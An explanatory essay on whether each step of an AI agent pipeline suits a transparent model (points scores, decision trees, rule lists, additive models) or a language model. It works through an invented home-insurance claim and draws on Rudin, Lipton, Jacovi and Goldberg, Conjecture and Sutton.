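# Transparent Models or General Language Models for the Individual Reasoning Steps of AI Agents

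## What a step in an agent pipeline is, and what it means to inspect one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to get a task done. The model is a neural network that has learned from a huge body of writing to guess which token (a whole word or part of one) comes next, and on its own it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a surrounding program supplies instructions and documents, scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format (such as a request to look up a record), carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model.

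An agent pipeline is a program that completes a task in a sequence of steps. A language model does at least some of the steps, often with calls to outside tools. A step is one narrow operation with a defined input and output, such as extracting a date from a letter or scoring a claim. Some authors call a step a "primitive".

For each step, the builder of a pipeline must choose between a transparent model and a language model. A transparent model is one whose whole computation a person can read and follow, such as a short rule list, a small decision tree, a sparse linear score, or plain code. Researchers also call such models inherently interpretable. In a language-model step, the program sends a prompt to a large or small language model and uses the answer as the step's output. A language model can handle far more kinds of input, but nobody can read its computation directly.

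Usage of the word "agent" varies. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer fixed in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. Current usage largely reserves "agent" for the latter, according to *Inference after coding agents* (2026). In both, the programmer chooses between a transparent model and a language model, either for each step of the workflow or for each tool that the agent can call.

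Many systems mix the two. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on automating operations work, sorts systems by how much of the run depends on a language model. Fully coded workflows use no tokens. Hybrid workflows, which call a model at specific stages for interpretation or classification, are about 90% deterministic and use 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Systems in which agents reason their way through the task between fixed checkpoints are about 50% deterministic and use 10,000 to 50,000 tokens.

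### An invented claim pipeline

The following example is invented. A policyholder writes to her home insurer that a washing-machine hose burst and ruined a floor and a sofa. She wants £2,400, apologises for writing nine days after the event, and cannot find the receipts. The insurer's pipeline handles her letter in six steps:

1. Extract the facts from the letter: date, cause, damaged items, sum claimed, receipts.
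2. Look up the policy: start date, cover, limits, earlier claims.
3. Check the conditions: whether the policy was in force, whether it covers burst hoses, whether the sum is within the limit.
4. Score the claim from 0 to 10 for how much it needs a closer look before payment.
5. Route the claim to payment, to a claims handler or to an investigator.
6. Write the reply.

Real insurers run pipelines like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Its seven components are a planner, a security monitor, a coverage check, a weather check, a fraud check, a payout calculation and an audit summary. A person then decides on payment. Allianz calls all seven components "AI agents", although ordinary database code can often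 check a policy's cover or a weather record.

Steps 2 and 3 of the invented pipeline suit code because a policy number has one matching record and a date either falls within the period of cover or does not. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper on dividing work between programs and language models, classes looping, branching, sequencing and error handling as operations that are correct only if the computer executes them exactly as specified. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) builds on that division with a framework in which source code fixes the order of steps, the branches and the tool calls, and the language model reasons only inside the steps the code assigns to it.

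Steps 1 and 6 require working with natural language. A claimant may write that the hose failed "the night we were at my sister's" instead of giving a date, and no programmer can list every such phrase beforehand. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a home insurance claim as its example of work that relies heavily on unstructured data, where older rule-based automation struggles. The builder can still attach an output contract to step 1, which is an automatic check that stops the run if, for example, the date is missing.

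People disagree about steps 4 and 5. By the time step 4 runs, the main facts are in named fields, and lenders have long used simple formulas to score people from such fields. Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, stated in a 2011 report that it trained its credit models with logistic regression, a linear method, partly for interpretability. But a letter also contains information outside those fields, such as signs that the story is inconsistent or that the damage does not fit the cause. In its guide, OpenAI compares a rules engine for payment fraud to a checklist, and a language-model agent to an experienced investigator who notices suspicious activity even when no rule has been broken. OpenAI is a vendor and gives no measurements to support the analogy, and it accepts in the same guide that a deterministic solution may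 suffice where a task does not clearly call for an agent. *LLM-as-Code* lists "making judgment calls" among the operations for a language model, but people still disagree about whether scoring a claim is a judgment call or a calculation.

People disagree about routing for similar reasons. If only the score matters, step 5 needs two thresholds: it pays claims that score 0 to 2, sends those that score 3 to 5 to a handler, and sends those that score 6 or more to an investigator. But a letter that mentions a solicitor or a recent death may need to go to someone else, whatever the score. Anthropic says either a language model or a traditional classifier can do the routing, provided it sorts the inputs accurately.

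### The scoring step in five forms

Suppose steps 1 to 3 have produced these facts about the burst hose: the policy was 40 days old at the time of the loss, the claim is for £2,400, there are no receipts, the policyholder made one other claim in the past three years, and she reported the loss after nine days. The claim and all the scores below are invented.

A points score adds a fixed number for each condition that holds.

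| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Policy less than 60 days old at the loss | 3 |
| Sum above £2,000 | 2 |
| No receipts | 2 |
| Two or more other claims in three years | 2 |
| Reported more than 30 days after the loss | 1 |

The burst hose scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Statisticians call this a sparse linear score. It is linear because it is a weighted sum and sparse because it uses few inputs.

A decision tree with three splits needs only two answers for any claim:

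- Was the policy less than 60 days old at the loss?
  - If yes: are there receipts? With receipts the score is 4, without them 8.
  - If no: is the sum above £5,000? Above it the score is 5, otherwise 1.

The burst hose lands on 8.

In a rule list the order matters, because the first rule that fits decides:

1. If the policy is less than 60 days old and there are no receipts, score 8.
2. Otherwise, if there are two or more other claims in three years, score 6.
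3. Otherwise, if the sum is above £5,000, score 5.
4. Otherwise, score 1.

The first rule applies, so the score is again 8. A person can write such a list by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from past cases. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a learned list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age and number of past crimes.

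An additive model (a generalized additive model, or GAM) replaces the fixed points with one curve per input and adds their heights. The curve for policy age might start at 4.0 on the first day and fall to zero by day 180. At 40 days it is 2.9. The other curves contribute 1.3 for the sum claimed, 2.1 for the missing receipts, 0.4 for the other claim and 0.1 for the nine-day delay. With a baseline of 0.5, the total is 7.3. A reader can plot each curve and see that policies aged 59 and 61 days get nearly the same score, whereas their points scores differ by three.

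The fifth form is a prompt to a language model:

> You assess home insurance claims. Read the letter and the policy record. Rate from 0 to 10 how much this claim needs a closer look before payment. Give weight to new policies, large sums, missing receipts and anything in the account that does not fit together. Answer with the number and one sentence explaining it.

The answer might be 7, with the reason that the policy is new and the receipts are missing. All five forms send this claim to the investigator, but only because the example was built that way. The first four use only five fields, while the language model also receives the letter itself, including the apology, the spelling and the story of the hose.

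In Rudin's terms, the first four each have a constraint on their form, such as sparsity or additivity, that makes them useful to someone. Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguished three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand how the learning algorithm arrives at a model. For some models, such as linear ones, they can also prove that training will settle on a single solution.

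The small tree above is simulatable because anyone can run it in their head. Additive models are mostly decomposable, according to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018). A patient reader can also simulate a whole additive model if it has five curves. If it has two hundred, the reader can still study any single curve but can't add them all up mentally.

If the insurer's tree grows to a thousand leaves, it has 999 splits, too many for anyone to hold in mind, so it is no longer simulatable. It is still decomposable, since every split is a plain question about a claim. It can also keep its algorithmic transparency. A common way to grow a tree is to try the possible splits at each point, keep the one that reduces error most, and stop at a set limit. A person can state that procedure in full and repeat it on the same data. The guarantee is weaker than for a linear model,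 because choosing the best split at each point does not ensure the best tree overall.

A single claim, however, passes through only a small part of the thousand-leaf tree, about ten questions if the tree is evenly balanced. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of the computation for a single input. The tree does quite well by the second measure, so a claims handler can check why this letter scored 8. But an auditor cannot learn how the tree affects claimants in general by reading it.

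In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) describe a tree of this size, with 681 leaves, that approximates a neural network steering a simulated vessel into dock. Its leaves lie at depths from 5 to 15. They judge the tree too large to be simulatable, although its subtrees still are. They count any tree as algorithmically transparent because mathematical tools can analyse it, which is a looser test than Lipton's.

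There is no agreed size at which a model stops being simulatable. Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but expects human limits to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Researchers who want simulatable trees set their own limits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, capped the depth of its standard trees and also tested a method that searches for provably minimal ones. Model type is therefore a poor guide to transparency. Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

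A model's inputs matter as much as its size. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If the three-split tree used "behavioural factor 7" from a data broker, anyone could still compute its output in seconds without knowing what the factor meant. The weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. Lipton observes that the weight a linear model gives to vaccination when it predicts flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The 2 points for missing receipts could likewise shift if the insurer added a sixth condition.

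A large language model has none of the three properties. According to *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters are too big for a person to inspect or comprehend unit by unit. Lipton found that deep learning in general lacks algorithmic transparency. He adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency either. This applies to the claims handler who would otherwise do step 4.

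### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who cannot follow a computation can still ask for an explanation of its result. A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the fact by something other than the computation that made the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the output.

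The language model's one-sentence reason for its score is that the policy is new and the receipts are missing. If the claimant's poor spelling had raised the score from 4 to 7, that reason would still sound right to any claims handler, but it would not explain the score correctly. The points table hardly has this problem, because the list of points that the claim collected is the computation that produced the score.

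Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

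They conclude that human judges cannot establish faithfulness by looking at explanations, and that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. Their example is attention, which shows how strongly a language model weights each word and which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that. They also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Measuring those degrees is still hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

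### A readable instruction and a readable mechanism

The prompt for step 4 is in plain English, and a compliance officer could read it faster than the points table. But the prompt is only an instruction to the language model, and reading it doesn't show how the model turns a letter into a 7. When a points score is written in code, the computer executes the same text that a person reads.

The difference shows when somebody edits the text. If the insurer raises the threshold in the points table from £2,000 to £3,000, it can say before running anything that only claims above £2,000 and up to £3,000 will change, each losing two points. If it changes "large sums" in the prompt to "very large sums", it has to run the model on many claims to find out which ones change. The difference remains even if the insurer pastes the whole points table into the prompt, because the language model may well apply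 the same words correctly but is not guaranteed to.

*LLM-as-Code* gives an example with an even simpler instruction. A language model has to fetch a list of web pages, summarise them and write a report, and the model controls the loop. It may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop too early. The paper calls this a structural failure because a system that samples its output cannot guarantee exact repetition, however capable it is. The lack of a guarantee does not establish how often these errors occur, which has to be measured. A strong current model may rarely make them on a short list.

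### The choice and its costs

For every step, the builder can use a transparent model, a language model or a combination, such as a language model that fills in the fields and a points score that adds them up. Each choice sacrifices some accuracy, flexibility and explainability. Less accuracy at step 4 means that the insurer wrongly pays or investigates more claims. Less flexibility makes it harder to handle an unexpected letter, product or kind of fraud. Less explainability makes it harder to tell the woman with the burst hose why her claim went to an investigator.

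## The case for transparent models wherever they will do

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2018 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards cannot fully match the model it explains, because a complete match would be the model itself. She also argued that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on structured data, where every field means something to a person. If she is right on both points, a court that uses an unreadable model gains little accuracy and loses a true account of its decisions. She was writing about courts, hospitals and lenders, but scoring an insurance claim from five named fields is a similar problem.

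### Why an explanation cannot fully match its model

Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain a black box with a second, simpler model that reproduces most of its outputs. The simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because if it reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell whether theirs is one of those.

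An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still rely on a factor that the model doesn't use. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that ProPublica's model was only an approximation. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, without using race itself. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

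The premise is weaker for single decisions than for whole models. One claim's path through the thousand-leaf tree explains the decision on that claim briefly and exactly, though it is only part of the tree. Rudin accepts this, and describes a loan model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is sufficient. The lender can show an applicant just the ground that applied to her. But this works because the model lists its grounds separately, and a language model that scores a letter has no such list.

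### Where simple models keep up

Rudin argues that on structured data with meaningful features, neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) are often no more accurate than logistic regression or a short rule list, despite the common assumption that more complex models are more accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection records, repair tickets and cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and reprocessing it.

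The same could happen at step 4 of the claims pipeline. Suppose an additive model's curve shows a surprisingly high score for missing receipts, and a claims handler realises that the extraction step records photographed receipts as missing. The insurer can then repair the field and refit the model. It could also find this fault if a language model produced the score, but there would be no curve to draw attention to the problem.

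Her other example is a 2018 contest in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Her team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes. Both examples come from projects she worked on, so they show that readable models can perform as well as black boxes, but not how often they do.

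Rudin says the choice of algorithm does affect performance on raw data such as images and sound, although she hopes researchers can build readable structure into neural networks there too. A claimant's letter is more like a sound file than a credit record. Her argument therefore applies to step 4, once the facts are in named fields, but not to step 1, which stays with the language model.

She has further reasons for wanting readable models where the stakes are high. Judges often know things that the database does not contain. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see inside the score may not realise that she has to allow for it. Long questionnaires also invite mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if people mistype 1% of them, at least one error will turn up in over half of all forms. (With exactly 130 independent answers the share is 73%.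 With the five fields of the claims score it is 5%.)

Readable models take more work to build, because the analyst has to know the domain and solve a harder optimisation problem. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. She suggests that lawmakers forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require the organisation to report how well readable methods performed. The builder of a pipeline can follow the milder rule without a law by fitting a points score to past claims before writing a prompt, then keeping the results of both.

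### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main exhibit is the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how it works. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

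share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates, for each unfinished list, the lowest value that any completion could reach. If that value is already worse than that of the best finished list, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its completions. Once no candidates remain, the best list is provably optimal. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made from the conditions supplied, so a model of another kind may still be better.

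Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part a list learned from the other nine. The lists differed slightly from round to round and were right in 66.5% of cases on average (standard deviation 1.8 points). COMPAS was right in 66.0% (standard deviation 1.9 points) when a medium or high score counted as a prediction of arrest.

Neither result is impressive, since both methods misjudge about one person in three. COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity helps, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says its documentation suggests a model people could read if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret model with 130 questions was not measurably more accurate than one that used only age, sex and prior offences.

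The same experiment gives better evidence on whether complex models are more accurate. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other learning algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The results varied far more between the ten parts of the data than between algorithms. However, they ran most of the other algorithms with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved some of them. The algorithms did differ on a second task, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. Logistic regression and two others found the most weapons but raised the most false alarms, while CORELS found fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms.

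The rule list also lets people see where a racial disparity could come from. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. None of the learned lists used race, even when the algorithm could choose it. But the rules use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants). Angelino and colleagues do not claim that their lists are fair, but they say a model's fairness is much easier to debate when everybody can see the model. Here, a critic can point to the third rule and ask whether prior offences measure a person's conduct or the attention of the police.

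### The Rashomon set

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect results like this in many fields. It concerns data that many different models describe about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea exact. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f on the training data, for instance the share of cases it gets wrong, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin ε, the Rashomon set is

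{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model in a class F errs on 33% of cases and ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that errs on 34% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

A large Rashomon ratio makes it likely that the Rashomon set contains a simple model. Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of F, the chance that all 526 fell outside the set would be about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models in F were in the set, that chance would rise to about 59%. Semenova and colleagues calculate that the simple class would then need 5,156 members for their guarantee of near-best accuracy to hold with 99% probability.

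Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call their example artificial. They also prove a more realistic version, which assumes that the loss is smooth (similar models have similar losses) and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model.

The size of the Rashomon set depends heavily on noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study outcomes that nobody could fully predict from the data, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job and stays out of trouble. In such data, a complex model fits chance patterns in the training sample that do not recur. An analyst who tests it on held-out cases sees that it does worse there and moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is good. Across 19 datasets, this share fell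 as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more terms. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels at random in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. Datasets that were cleaner to begin with had smaller Rashomon sets.

This fits the re-arrest data, where every method levelled off at about two cases in three. It also suggests that the argument helps little with problems that have a clean answer depending on many details at once. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and the size of the set more than theorems do.

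The theory can't guarantee in advance that a particular problem has a simple, accurate model. If the set is small, it may contain no simple model. The version of the set that matters for new cases depends on the true distribution of the data, which nobody can observe. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, describes a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, a simple model of similar accuracy may exist. An insurer could try this on its past claims in an afternoon. Finding the simple model may take longer, because some of these searches are computationally hard.

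The choice of features limits the argument more than the noise does. Every model in F uses the same inputs. If fraudulent claimants tend to describe damage that does not fit the cause, and no field records the mismatch, even the best model in a very large Rashomon set for the five fields can be less accurate than a language model that reads the letter. Similar scores from several algorithms would not reveal the problem, because they would all lack the same information. The insurer would have to add a field for the mismatch, probably filled in by a language model, and see whether the points score improves.

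A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because equally accurate models can decide the same case differently. Suppose the points table and the three-split tree for scoring claims are right equally often. A woman who has held her policy for 200 days claims £6,000 without receipts, and has made two other claims in three years. She scores 6 on the points table, so her claim goes to an investigator, but she scores 5 on the tree, which would send it to a claims handler. She can at least ask why the insurer picked the table. Rudin regards this choice between models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, though she notes that some researchers in the field disagree.

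### Code where possible, learned parts where necessary

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, reach a similar preference from software engineering. In *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture's 2023 proposal, they use "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. This includes most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. They accept that useful systems will need some Magic, but ask builders to use as little as they can and to keep track of where it is and why they needed it. Rust programmers do something similar when they mark code "unsafe" because it falls outside the language's guarantees about memory.

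Conjecture aims to limit what a system can do. It wants AI that solves problems the way people do and stays within roughly human abilities, so that existing laws and institutions can cope with it. For example, it wants a system that plays chess well to do so for the same reasons people do. This plan for general AI is far more ambitious than replacing one step in a claims pipeline, but the working method is the same.

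*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) applies the method to everyday development. Leahy and Alfour want "cognitive software", meaning programs for tasks that one could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but cannot yet express in ordinary code. The scoring prompt in step 4 is an example of such instructions. They complain that developers now give these instructions to a neural network and hope it follows them. A programmer can test one part of a conventional program in isolation, whereas fixing a neural network's behaviour on one evaluation often breaks it unpredictably on another.

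They also argue that readable code makes it easier to hold people responsible. If a social network's code contained a line that made users from an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If a learned recommender has the same effect, no such line exists, and the company can blame the algorithm.

Leahy and Alfour's example of a better system is Voyager, a research project in which the language model GPT-4 played Minecraft only by writing small programs, which later programs could reuse. People can review such programs before they run, pause them while they run and study the trace afterwards. Leahy and Alfour admit that the collection of programs got messy. For example, Voyager wrote a sensible "mineCoalOre" and later a "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

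Neither text offers a theory for predicting which tasks code can do. The definition of cognitive software covers only what people have not yet managed to code, so builders have to find the boundary by trying. Leahy and Alfour do say that small programs are poorly suited to tasks that must run fast, tasks that depend on style or "vibes", and facts that a model needs in the background while it does something else. For these they propose teaching a model one piece of knowledge at a time, checking how it generalised, and undoing the change if it went wrong. They call this research highly speculative and say that starting from an "empty" model would be too expensive for them to attempt.

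The essay also promotes Conjecture's own development platform, and it reports no measurements. Its claims about testing and responsibility are plausible for any step that a programmer can write out in full, but it gives no evidence on how many steps of a real pipeline can be written that way.

### Objections

If faithfulness is judged by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, one answer to Rudin is that an imperfect explanation may be good enough. For some purposes it clearly is. An insurer checking whether its model relies on postcodes across 10,000 claims can learn a lot from a summary that is right nine times in ten, provided the errors do not all fall on one group. But a summary with that error rate may be wrong about the only claim that the woman with the burst hose has.

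Others argue that a rejected borrower needs only a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the decision, and not an account of the model. Rudin replies that there are usually several such changes. The borrower might have succeeded with $5,000 less debt and more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. The useful answer is the change that is easiest for her, and the lender does not know which one that is. A readable model lets her work through the alternatives herself.

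Some people also defend secrecy because they expect people to game a score they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score is hard to game because people improve it by improving what it measures, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. That works less well for fraud, since a dishonest claimant who learns that missing receipts count 2 points against a claim can forge some. An insurer can avoid much of the problem by showing the points table to auditors and courts without printing it on the claim form, but honest claimants then lose part of the benefit of transparency.

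A more serious difficulty for Conjecture is that developers tend to give up legibility for more capability. In Conjecture's own example, Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built with a great deal of hand-crafted work, was far weaker than AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. Leahy and Alfour complain that developers can now make AI more capable just by adding data, without understanding it any better, which explains why a company under competitive pressure would make that trade. Rudin thinks that a skilful analyst can often build a readable model that finds the same patterns as a black box, but chess suggests that this has limits. Each chess position has a definite best result, with no noise, so the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect a few simple rules to match the best player. An insurer has to measure whether predicting fraud is more like chess or more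 like predicting re-arrest.

Readers of the 2023 proposal also doubted that it could arrive in time. Conjecture had conceded that its path to general AI was the slower one. In the comments, one reader wrote that the project would have needed to start seven years earlier, and another asked whether it could gain ground only if lawmakers banned its competitors. A third pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a rival team started nearly seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. That team caught up by using a faster method, whereas Conjecture was proposing a slower one.

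Competition with the newest language models matters much less for a single step. An insurer's points score only has to sort claims well enough at step 4, and it works just as well after a better language model comes out. New kinds of fraud do make the score worse, and somebody then has to notice and change the table.

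## The case for a general language model at each step

A points score works no better or worse when a better language model comes out. Many engineers who build agents see this as a drawback because they expect language models to keep improving. They would rather give a step to a general model now than maintain a hand-made part that they think a model will soon outperform.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess researchers spent years encoding what they understood about the game, but in 1997 a program built on massive search beat the world champion. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech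 recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and the knowledge starts to get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design for the computers they have, and far more computing power becomes available soon after the project ends.

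This history does not settle what an insurer should do at step 4. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation. The soft reading describes past comparisons, and scoring a claim may not resemble them. On the re-arrest data, for example, the more complex methods had no measurable advantage. CORELS also finds its rule lists by search and learning, the methods Sutton recommends. His lesson counts most against hand-written rules and hand-picked inputs.

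### Letters and mixed documents

Much of an agent's input is language, or documents that mix language with tables and pictures. The claim for the burst hose might arrive as a letter with four photographs, a plumber's invoice and a forwarded email. A transparent model can't use these documents until something has converted them into fields. OpenAI recommends agents for work with this kind of material, for decisions with many exceptions, and for rule sets that have become too complicated to update easily.

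The case for a language model is strong at step 1, reasonable at step 4, and absent at steps 2 and 3. Only step 1 has to deal with language, because the later steps receive dates and sums. But a language model that reads the whole file at step 4 may notice if the plumber dated his invoice two days before the hose burst, whereas the insurer can add a field for that mismatch only after somebody has thought of it.

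### Instructions instead of training data

An insurer needs past claims with known outcomes and somebody to choose the fields if it wants to learn a points score from data, but it can write a prompt without either. OpenAI advises builders to turn existing operating procedures and policy documents into instructions, and suggests that a language model can do this. The insurer could have a first prompt for step 4 within a day, based on the manual its claims handlers already use.

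This advantage is smaller than it looks. An experienced handler can also write a points table without any data, and the insurer should test either version before relying on it. OpenAI's first rule for choosing a model is to set up evaluations, and evaluating step 4 requires claims for which someone has already decided the correct treatment.

A prompt also costs money every time it runs, whereas a points score costs practically nothing. Stephen (2026), in *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, reports that the cost of an agent that summarises sales calls at Vercel, a web hosting company, fell from about $1.00 to about $0.25 per call after the team replaced most of its custom tools with general ones. At those prices, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year would pay $200,000 or $50,000 a year for a single step, though a short letter should cost less to process than a sales call.

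Supporters of language models expect prices to keep falling, and builders can already reduce the cost. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), input text that the service has stored from an earlier request costs a tenth of the normal price. Suppose the prompt for step 4 has 3,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are the same for every claim. Once the service has stored those, the insurer pays for the equivalent of 2,500 × 0.1 + 500 = 750 tokens of input, a quarter of the full price. Even the full price is probably less than the cost of ten minutes of a claims handler's time. Cost is therefore a weak objection to using a model for work that a person would otherwise do, but a much stronger one if a line of code could do it.

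### Cases nobody planned for

Suppose the burst hose also soaked a box of cassettes holding the only recordings of the claimant's late father. The form has fields for the item, its age and its replacement price. The extraction step can enter "cassettes, 30 years, £10" and pass every check, although most of the letter is about a loss that the form has no field for. Without any instruction about cassettes, a language model that reads the letter can pick out the recordings, check whether the policy pays for restoration and pass the claim to a person.

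Some designers also let the model choose the order of the steps. *Primitives over Pipelines* (Malik, 2026), an essay from the software company Rubric Labs, compares two designs for a shopping assistant. In the first, a fixed pipeline lists, searches and displays products in the same order for every request. In the second, which Malik prefers, the language model has three small functions for listing products, fetching one product and displaying results, and it calls them in whatever order the request needs. If a customer asks about a particular shirt, the model can fetch it directly.

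The claims pipeline could work the same way. When a policyholder writes only to ask whether her policy covers burst hoses, a free agent can look up the policy and answer. The six-step pipeline would instead search her letter for a date and a sum, find neither, and stop at the output contract.

Malik reports no measurements. He also wants each function to behave predictably given the same inputs, which ordinary code does and a language model may not. An insurer could accept his whole argument and still give the agent a points score as one of its functions.

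A language model's output is unpredictable because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same letter can diverge at one word and end with different scores. The builder can have the program always take the most probable token, but a hosted service may still give slightly different results because rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations.

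Suppose the model scores the burst hose at 7 in 80% of runs and at 5 in the rest. One such claim in five would then go to a handler instead of an investigator, and nobody could tell the claimant why. Anthropic suggests running some tasks several times and deciding the answer by vote. If the runs are independent, a majority of three gives a 7 about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, at three and five times the cost. Voting makes the score more consistent, but if 7 is wrong, it also makes the error more frequent.

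Supporters can fairly reply that two claims handlers also disagree, and that a model whose scores vary on unusual letters may still be right more often than a table that ignores what is unusual about them. That answers the objection about average accuracy, but a claimant will still want to know why her claim went to an investigator when her neighbour, who suffered the same loss, was paid the same day. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey of 45 systems. They consider fixed pipelines useful where reproducibility is critical, and plans made during the run useful where early results may change the approach.

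### Better models without a redesign

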